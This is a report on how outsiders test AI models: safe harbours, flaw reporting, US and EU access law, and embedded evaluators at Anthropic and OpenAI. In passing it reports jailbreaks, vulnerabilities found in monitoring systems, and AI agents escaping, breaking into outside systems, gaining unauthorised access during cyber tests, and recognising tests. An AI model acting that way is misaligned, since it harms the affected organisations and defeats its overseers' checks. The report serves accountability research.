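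The most immediate risk is a ban. A company can close an account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal, and the researcher also loses access for other work. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows prosecutions and civil lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, which can include software.

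The best-documented case involves Midjourney, an image generator. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the safe-harbour paper, tested whether it copied existing images. Midjourney banned Southen repeatedly and kept the subscription fees. It also changed its terms to threaten users who tried to violate intellectual property rights with legal action or a permanent ban. Southen opened more accounts and finished the project. Longpre and colleagues say that such bans quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and that Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

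The paper also reports suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, but withholds most details to protect the researchers. Its evidence comes from people who went ahead with safety research, so it can't show how many others gave up. Fear of bans seems to have influenced what people study. Much of the independent testing concentrated on Meta's Llama models, because someone who downloads the weights has no account that could be suspended.

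### Safe harbours and shared flaw reports

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue, prosecute or ban people who test a system in good faith. Longpre and colleagues asked companies to offer both a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company would treat the research as authorised, waive any terms that forbid it, and promise not to sue. Under the technical one, it would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, and it would offer an open appeals process and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. In return, testers would stay within an agreed scope, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

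The most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic kept that decision for themselves at the time. This gives researchers little protection, because a company can decide that a critic acted in bad faith after reading the findings. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or nonprofits approve researchers, with each institution responsible for any misuse through its access keys. Alternatively, an independent body could review suspensions afterwards. OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to some research on model safety, though the scope remained unclear.

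These promises protect testers but don't ensure that the flaws they find get fixed. In 2025, Longpre and researchers from more than a dozen institutions proposed a wider system, which Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) summarises. It combined the two safe harbours with a standard report form and a Disclosure Coordination Center, a public clearing house for known flaws and developers' efforts to fix them. Models with similar training data or designs can share a flaw, so a report to one company may leave the others exposed. The proposal drew on software security, where companies often pay outsiders for reports through bug bounties.

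*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced a working form called FLARE-AI. The form has six required fields and an optional path of up to 30, and it prepares one report for every organisation the flaw affects. Filing separately with a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but when the tool launched in July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it directly.

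### What US law protects

In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy's definition covers testing, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability". That clearly includes finding a prompt that makes a chatbot leak passwords, but probably not gathering evidence that the chatbot gives poorer patients worse advice, which is more a matter of fairness than security. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* adds that the policy does not affect civil liability, so a company could still sue a researcher whom prosecutors would not charge.

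Researchers had asked for an exemption from section 1201 of US copyright law to study bias and other harmful outputs of AI systems. In October 2024, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusing it, but for reasons that mostly favour testers. The office concluded that jailbreak prompts, new accounts opened with valid details, and pauses between requests to avoid usage limits probably don't count as circumvention, so testers didn't need an exemption for them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed this part of the decision in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. The Copyright Office stressed that it was not endorsing these practices and that hacking a login system could still break the law.

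The office also examined the Midjourney case and found some evidence that the bans had hindered Southen's research, but none that section 1201 had. The obstacle was the company's control over its own service. Because a company can close an account without going to court, testers who only write prompts need the technical safe harbour more urgently than a change in copyright law.

The Copyright Office's denial of an exemption for AI security research doesn't settle whether such research deserves protection. An official told IPWatchdog that the decision was not a comment on the underlying policy (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the office must consult, had made a different recommendation.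 Supporters can apply again in the next rulemaking, three years after this one.

### What companies accept

Company promises have started to cover more kinds of testing. IBM's (2025) safe harbour still concerned security flaws. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, released a standard safe harbour for AI testing. According to CyberScoop, it is meant to protect people who study AI safety and unintended outputs as well as security. It protects testers only if the company whose system they test has adopted it.

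Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reviewed how the leading developers handled reports of jailbreaks in August 2026:

| Developer's programme | Who can report a jailbreak | Can the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for weapons-related outputs | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | Only with the company's consent |
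| Anthropic's cyber programme for its model Fable 5 | Anyone, without pay | Yes, after agreeing on the timing |
| Google DeepMind's, Meta's and SpaceXAI's security programmes | Nobody, because they exclude jailbreaks | Not applicable |

The weapons bounties cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Anthropic's confidentiality rule applies even to flaws it has fixed, so the public can't learn how long a repair took. Anthropic set looser terms for its cyber programme, which it introduced after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its hacking abilities. This suggests that outside pressure influenced the terms more than the type of danger did.

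Barton-Cooper also describes reporting a jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and receiving only an automated reply. This is one person's account, and both writers work for organisations involved in AI safety research or testing. But it fits their argument that a company may prefer not to acknowledge such a report, because a written record of a danger could later help someone sue the company for negligence.

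### Objections to a safe harbour

Abusers could claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection depends on conduct, so someone who commits fraud or hides a flaw to sell it has broken the rules and can't claim protection. Similarly, HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* excludes research done for extortion.

This reply works better for lawsuits than for account bans. A court can examine afterwards what a tester did, but by then an abuser whose account stayed open may already have the dangerous text. The DEF CON report found that the most successful attacks were difficult to tell from ordinary prompts, which makes the problem look harder. Requiring prior approval by a university would exclude many impostors, but also many journalists and independent testers. A company could reasonably keep its strictest checks for weapons-related requests and let anyone test for flattery or bias.

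Companies also worry about receiving too many weak reports. At DEF CON, graders rejected more than half of the submissions even though participants had clear instructions. An easier form could increase the number of reports faster than their quality. To offset this, FLARE-AI collects the details a company needs to reproduce the flaw, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to grade reports against a public standard. Contests provide some evidence that software can do part of the grading. In one run by the security startup Gray Swan, automated judges made the initial decisions and the UK's AISI reviewed appeals by hand. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped fund the $171,800 prize pool, which suggests that developers will pay for reports when someone else sorts them.

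A test may also make a model reveal someone's personal data. Under the proposed rules, the tester must then stop, report the flaw at once and delete all copies of the data. A shared reporting system needs the same care, since sending one report to a dozen organisations could spread the data further. Some material is illegal even to possess. FLARE-AI does not accept images of child sexual abuse and directs people to the authorities instead. A company's promise not to sue does not protect testers from criminal law, so people who test image generators need clear rules from governments.

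Another dispute is whether a company can fix a jailbreak before the finder publishes it. Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work, and directs users to feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples, in which case a 90-day delay gives a company time to protect its users. If Google is right, publication after 90 days could give abusers a method that still works, though they could also find it independently if it were kept secret.

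### Permission to prompt and access to internals

None of these promises gives outsiders access to a closed model's activations. Longpre and colleagues present the technical safe harbour as a precondition for deeper access, which companies would have to grant separately. An analyst who broke into a company's servers to get the activations would be outside the proposed protection and could face prosecution.

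People who study open-weight models need a safe harbour less. The Copyright Office found no example of section 1201 hindering research on models that people ran themselves. A journalist who moves sliders on Neuronpedia depends more on the site's rules than on the goodwill of the company that trained the model, and a developer's promise of safe harbour wouldn't bind the site's owner. HackerOne told the Copyright Office about a related gap, where a developer may invite tests of its model but a business that uses the model in its own product does not.

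The two kinds of testing can still support each other. Suppose a journalist finds a feature that makes an open model praise bad poems, and notices which kinds of message activate it. The journalist could then send similar messages to a closed chatbot and count how often it flatters the writer. This second step may be more productive than the first, since varied, automatically generated prompts helped AuditBench's agents more than any white-box tool did. But unlike the first step, it needs the company's permission, which would have to cover testing on that scale. The journalist also could show only that the chatbot flatters people, not which feature inside it is responsible.

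## The European Union's rules on access for researchers and evaluators

Outsiders normally need a company's permission to test its closed chatbot on a large scale, but two European Union laws can oblige companies to give outsiders access. The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a right to data from the largest online services. The AI Act regulates AI models, and a code of practice drawn up under it calls for developers of the most powerful models to bring in independent evaluators.

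### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers their right of access. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces it. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It is unsettled how much of the chatbot the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million Europeans who use its search function are only some of its users, and that the chat function doesn't always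 search the web. They think OpenAI may also have to assess the chat function's risks, as a system related to the search engine.

Researchers can ask for two kinds of data. For data that anyone can see on the service, they apply directly to the company. For internal data they must first become "vetted researchers", and a national regulator decides whether they qualify. The detailed rules are in European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025. Applicants must:

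- belong to a research organisation, which can be a university or a nonprofit whose main purpose is research
- declare that they are independent of commercial interests relevant to the project, and disclose its funding
- show that they can keep the data secure and confidential
- explain why the project needs this data, and for what period
- promise to publish the results free of charge

The research must also concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, fundamental rights or public health. An academic studying whether a chatbot misleads voters could qualify, but a newspaper journalist probably couldn't, because they don't work for a research organisation. An analyst at a regulator may not need vetting, because Article 40 separately lets the Commission and the regulator in the company's home country demand data to check compliance.

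Applicants can file with the regulator in their own country, but the regulator in the country where the company is established decides. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. If the deciding regulator approves the application, it sends the company a "reasoned request", which sets the deadline and the conditions of access.

The company can ask for changes only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that handing it over would create a significant weakness in its security or in the protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. Commercial interests can justify a safer method of access but not an automatic refusal.

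The regulator has 80 working days to decide on an application and can extend this if it gives reasons. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, and the regulator has 15 days to answer. If the company disagrees with the answer, it has five working days to request mediation. The two sides then have 20 working days to appoint a mediator, and the mediation can last 40 working days. If mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands. If every step takes the maximum time, the process lasts nearly eight months, not counting any extension or court case.

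The regulation's examples of data include what individual users saw, how a service personalises recommendations, the results of tests on new features, and records of changes to moderation systems. For a chatbot, the test results could be very useful because they might show that a company knew a new version flattered users more and released it anyway, which researchers could not establish by prompting the chatbot.

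The list is open-ended, but it doesn't mention a model's weights or activations. The first ground for changes could apply to a request for activations from past conversations, since these are normally discarded after the model replies. The second would apply to a request for weights. Article 40 therefore mainly provides outside-the-box access, and it is unclear whether researchers could use it to examine a model's internals.

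### The first year of applications

According to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), the regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. Most were for social media data, and some concerned AI features.

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) is one early applicant's account of its rejection. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar, wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the portal opened. In February 2026 the Irish regulator told them they had failed five of the seven requirements.

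The Irish regulator found that the applicants hadn't proved they were researchers, although they worked full time at two Dutch universities, because their documents weren't in one of its official languages. It also wanted more information about their independence, their data security, their reasons for needing the data, and what they would publish. No part of the refusal they describe concerned their skill at analysing data. The applicants, two of whom had taken part in a pilot project on how the procedure should work, concluded that an applicant needs the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

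As of September, regulators had approved no applications for internal data, according to notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. The normal deadline for all 49 applications in the May count had passed by about then, so regulators must have rejected them or taken extra time, or the applicants had withdrawn.

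Weller's account conflicts with that of Vermeulen and Lemoine, who wrote twelve days earlier that AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, was already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. AlgorithmWatch may have only applied for access, or Weller's information may have been out of date. Even if AlgorithmWatch did have access, it was a rare exception after almost a year.

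### The fine against X

The right to access publicly visible data is older, and the Commission has enforced it. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) analyses the decision, which a committee of the US House of Representatives published.

For five months after the right took effect, X had no procedure for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three employees handled them part-time, and X often asked an applicant about one point and then rejected the application on another. The data it provided matched what any customer could buy for $5,000 a month.

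The decision also settled several questions in researchers' favour. A company can't charge them for this access in a way that restricts their research, or turn them away merely because they have no affiliation or live outside the EU. Its terms of service also can't forbid eligible researchers from scraping, which means collecting public data with their own software. Researchers don't have to ask the company before they scrape, but if it blocks a scraper, it can require proof that the person using it is eligible.

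The EU announced on 15 July 2026 that it had accepted X's proposed remedies, as Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) reports. X is still fighting the fine in court, and in September the United States asked to join the case on X's side, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026). Companies also differ widely in how many researchers' applications they approve. X rejected about three quarters, while TikTok approved about three quarters, according to figures that Bruns recorded at another talk.

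Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the scraping rule to give researchers, including those at nonprofits, a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. But a chatbot writes its reply only when someone sends a prompt, whereas a social media post exists before the researcher collects it, so OpenAI could argue that the rule doesn't cover thousands of automated prompts. If the Commission disagreed, eligible researchers would have a legal right to do the kind of testing that now depends on a company's promise of safe harbour.

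### External evaluators under the AI Act

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations belongs in this class. Developers must evaluate these models and reduce the risks. The act doesn't explicitly call for outside evaluators, but the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, does.

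Signing the code is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the chapter, both the developer and independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk. The chapter names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for others. The flattery a journalist suspects in a chatbot might count as manipulation if its effect were serious enough, but an ordinary false claim in a company's advertising would not.

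Under the code, evaluators should get whatever access they need beyond an ordinary account, including, where appropriate, the model's activations, its written reasoning, and a version with as few safeguards as possible. They should also get relevant information about its training and earlier tests. As a guide, the code treats 20 working days as enough for most evaluations. The outside investigation of OpenAI's escaped agents, which was a different kind of job, lasted six days.

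"Where appropriate" is an important limit, because the developer makes the first judgement about what is appropriate. The code also has two exceptions. A developer can skip external evaluation if the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the full process. It can also skip external evaluation if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators, so a shortage of them weakens the requirement. In that case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

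After release, signatories should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. They aren't asked to provide activations. If evaluators act responsibly, the company promises not to retaliate legally or technically against them for testing or publishing, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 working days. This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, though their proposal usually allowed a longer delay of 90 days. But it protects only evaluators whom the company admits under its own criteria.

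### What the AI Office can demand

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office examine a model directly when a company's documents are not enough to tell whether the company complies, or when the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the act's panel of independent scientists. The office can demand access through an API or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording is broad enough to support a request for activations, though it doesn't mention them.

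The office can also appoint independent experts to do the work, so an outside specialist whom the developer didn't choose could examine a closed model. The code doesn't provide for this. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, the Commission sought to postpone the act's rules for high-risk AI systems but not its own enforcement powers over general-purpose models.

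US states require less than the EU. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators were involved before a release, but it doesn't require any developer to give outside evaluators access.

### Would an easier tool let more people qualify?

The European rules test applicants on different things:

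| Requirement | DSA, internal data | DSA, public data | Code of Practice, external evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | Research organisation | None | None |
| Independence | From commercial interests | From commercial interests | From the developer |
| Security | Proof that the applicant can protect the data | Proof that the applicant can protect the data | Information security and confidentiality |
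| Competence | No separate test | No separate test | Knowledge of the risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models |

Under the DSA, a no-code tool would do little to help anyone qualify for access, because regulators don't test whether applicants can program. A university that can't meet the security requirements will be turned down however easy the analysis is. But the tool could make access more useful to researchers who get it, since many social scientists know a lot about elections or public health but little about code.

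The Code of Practice does take competence into account, and a better interface could help a little with that. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses may understand the biological risk better than any AI company but have no experience of testing models. With an agent to run the experiments and a display to check them, it could do more of the work itself. It would still need someone who could tell a real finding from an artefact. The specialists in the sandbagging game had those skills and still flagged models that were not sandbagging, so fluency with a dashboard is not proof of competence.

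AuditBench is more promising as training. A new group could practise on its models, mixed with some sound ones, and report its successes and false alarms. Those results would give developers and the AI Office better evidence of the group's skill than degrees and job titles. The code neither requires nor rules out such a test.

### Examining a model without holding its weights

Developers of closed models are unlikely to hand out their weights, but the DSA's rules already describe an alternative for sensitive data, called a "secure processing environment". The data stay on a controlled computer, where researchers log in to work on them. Each researcher has a personal identity and sees only what the regulator's request covers. The operator must keep logs, prevent unauthorised copying and provide enough computing power for the project. A company can't forbid standard analytical tools unless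 the request allows it.

The same arrangement could work for a closed model. The weights would stay on the developer's machines or with a trusted host, while an evaluator used a page like Neuronpedia's to view features, steer the model and save the results. NDIF already runs remote experiments like this on open models, so the basic engineering exists. Neither European law requires companies to build such a service, but having one would make it easier to meet the code's request for activations "where appropriate".

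The host would still have to limit what users can export, because someone with unlimited activations and replies can use them to train an imitation of the model. The host would also need to log sessions and vet users more strictly than a public page does.

If the developer runs the environment, it can use those logs to see which suspicions an auditor is pursuing and prepare its defence before the auditor has finished. The code lets signatories use evaluators' results only to assess and reduce risk, and requires them to get permission before training on the tests, but an outsider would have trouble checking that they comply. The DSA's rules allow a third party to operate the environment, which would keep the logs from the developer, but the developer would then have to trust that party with its weights.

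The evaluator also has to know that the model on the screen is the one customers use. Goyal and colleagues simulated faked answers, but not a developer swapping the whole model. An evaluator could send the same prompts to the public service and compare the replies, though a careful developer could prepare for that too. A regulator with the power to inspect the company's servers could check more directly.

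## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Under the European code, developers should give evaluators access to a model's activations "where appropriate". Researchers were already debating in 2024 how much access auditors need. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let a few outside evaluators work in their offices, which gives some evidence about who was right.

### The argument over access

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who see only a model's outputs can't audit it rigorously. The result depends on the auditor's guesses about which inputs to try. If a chatbot refuses a harmful request, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the request, and an abuser who gets around the filter may find that the model complies. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

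Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, which doesn't expose a company's technology. The same test works on different systems and still works after a company retrains its model. It takes few enough resources to repeat often, and an auditor can run it before release or on situations that haven't arisen yet. Cen and Alur also think black-box access produces the firmest evidence, because a harmful reply is plainly something the system did. They warn that wider access can put trade secrets, security and personal data at risk.

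Some participants in this debate had an interest in the outcome. Three of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models and now has deeper access at OpenAI. On the other side, Casper and colleagues quote Google, which told the European Union in 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code.

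The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more than black-box tests, which can't show what developers intended or whether they follow good practice. To decide how much more, they treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, decides how much risk of a wrong verdict to tolerate, and works out what evidence could overturn the presumption.

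Suppose a company says its chatbot flatters users in at most 1% of replies. An auditor picks 100 replies at random and finds flattery in five. A chatbot with a 1% rate would produce five or more flattering replies in 100 only about 0.3% of the time, so the company's claim is probably false. The auditor can conclude this without seeing the model's activations. But suppose the company has to prove that its model sabotages fewer than one task in 10,000. To be 95% confident, the auditor would need to see about 30,000 tasks with no sabotage, and even that would work only if the model behaved the same way in tests as it does in real work.

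That condition may well fail, because models sometimes seem to recognise a test, as Anthropic's NLAs suggested. A developer could also fake the answers, and Goyal and colleagues' simulated auditors couldn't detect this from final decisions alone. But Cen and Alur are right that internal evidence can be inconclusive, as mislabelled features and AuditBench's hardest models showed. Black-box access therefore seems adequate for common faults visible in the output, such as flattery or bias. The case for deeper access is much stronger for rare faults, hidden faults, and questions about the company's own conduct.

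The security risk also depends on how a company grants access. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis on a model, including further training, but can't copy its weights. This removes most of the risk of theft. But evaluators would still learn secrets and become targets themselves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

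Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators have often received models too late, shortly before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model couldn't have caught them. A company may also use a powerful model internally long before releasing it. The danger then depends partly on how closely the company monitors that use, which an auditor can't learn by prompting the model.

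### What the companies agreed to

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar pledge. Outside evaluators with this kind of access are called embedded evaluators. Both companies chose their own.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, reports that six people from METR can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that they have company equipment and desks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

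METR takes no money from Anthropic for this kind of work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing data, so METR's evaluators relied partly on Anthropic's own AI to study the company.

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave. Each has a separate assignment. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The table compares these assignments with METR's at Anthropic.

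| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Limits on reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Nearly that of Anthropic's own risk team | Narrow redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Redactions and delays |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Redactions and delays; extra rules for what staff tell it |
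| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Redactions and delays; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and correcting training runs | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Only Goodfire's assignment centers on the model's activations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks much like contract work, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, and helping the people who train the model may get faults fixed quickly. But this means the evaluator with the best view of the model's internals does the least to inform the public. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire, although Mowshowitz cites a report that Goodfire turned the offer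 down.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December and will see the models' unedited written reasoning. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each person and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. It will also give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can hear complaints about access or redactions.

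The terms for Apollo Research cover how evaluators may use what employees tell them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish anything it learned from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

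Critics told NPR that OpenAI had fallen far short of Altman's pledge (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

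Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The restriction on conversations is probably the most limiting one, because outsiders can't ask for a record they don't know exists, and employees could tell them about it. An employee with a serious concern may also be the least willing to raise it while the company is listening.

### What METR found

METR's work shows what outside evaluators can produce with access, though much of it predates the October announcement. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for a pilot, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In May, METR (2026) judged that one conclusion in an earlier Anthropic risk report was inadequately supported, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

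The best-known review, published on 20 October, is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It assesses Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend. The three METR researchers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report, without the new employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

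Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do such harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also relies on claims that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the damage. Jurkovic and colleagues put much less weight on alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. This difference matters because limited capabilities will no longer be a reason for reassurance as the models improve.

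The internal version also led the reviewers to think that one safeguard, Anthropic's monitoring, was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because it included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. An academic with only the public report couldn't have reached that conclusion. Readers now know about the weakness, but they have to trust METR's account because the examples are still secret.

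METR had much deeper access for its next assessment. From August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, as Bot Mutiny summarises. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is rough, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

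The private version of the August report again differed from the public one. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was literally true, but few readers would have guessed how close to two the company's estimate was.

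METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Audits should produce this kind of finding because it tests a company's claim against evidence that only the company controls.

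The public can't check most of that evidence. Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than silent deletion because readers can see roughly where the gaps are, though not whether the missing evidence supports the conclusion.

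Preparing for an outside evaluator can also expose faults before the evaluator finds anything. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling material for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic notified everyone affected, widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, and found nothing else as serious.

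Small teams have also found weaknesses in monitoring systems. METR lists two three-week exercises in 2026. One METR employee tested Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and another tested OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. The crowd at DEF CON couldn't have found them, because the public has no access to these systems.

These findings came from transcripts, internal records, interviews and attacks on monitoring systems. Better displays of model features would have helped little with most of them. The evaluators needed permission to see the records and enough experience to know which ones to ask for.

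### Independence and secrecy

Cen and Alur distinguish an external auditor, whom the company hires, from a third-party auditor, whom it doesn't. Their examples of third parties include regulators, journalists and nonprofits. METR falls somewhere between the two because it takes no payment from Anthropic but is there by invitation.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people for the job, and points out that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

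Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. But a bank can't remove its examiners, and their regulator can order changes, whereas METR can only publish its findings and depends on Anthropic for continued access. Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office could appoint its own experts and fine a company that refused them access, which is closer to bank supervision.

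The evidence on the other points is more favourable to METR. Its list of updates reports about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money. METR bluntly criticised the August report, and Anthropic didn't stop publication. But we can infer little from that about how either side would behave if METR found something that threatened a major release. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its wording, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

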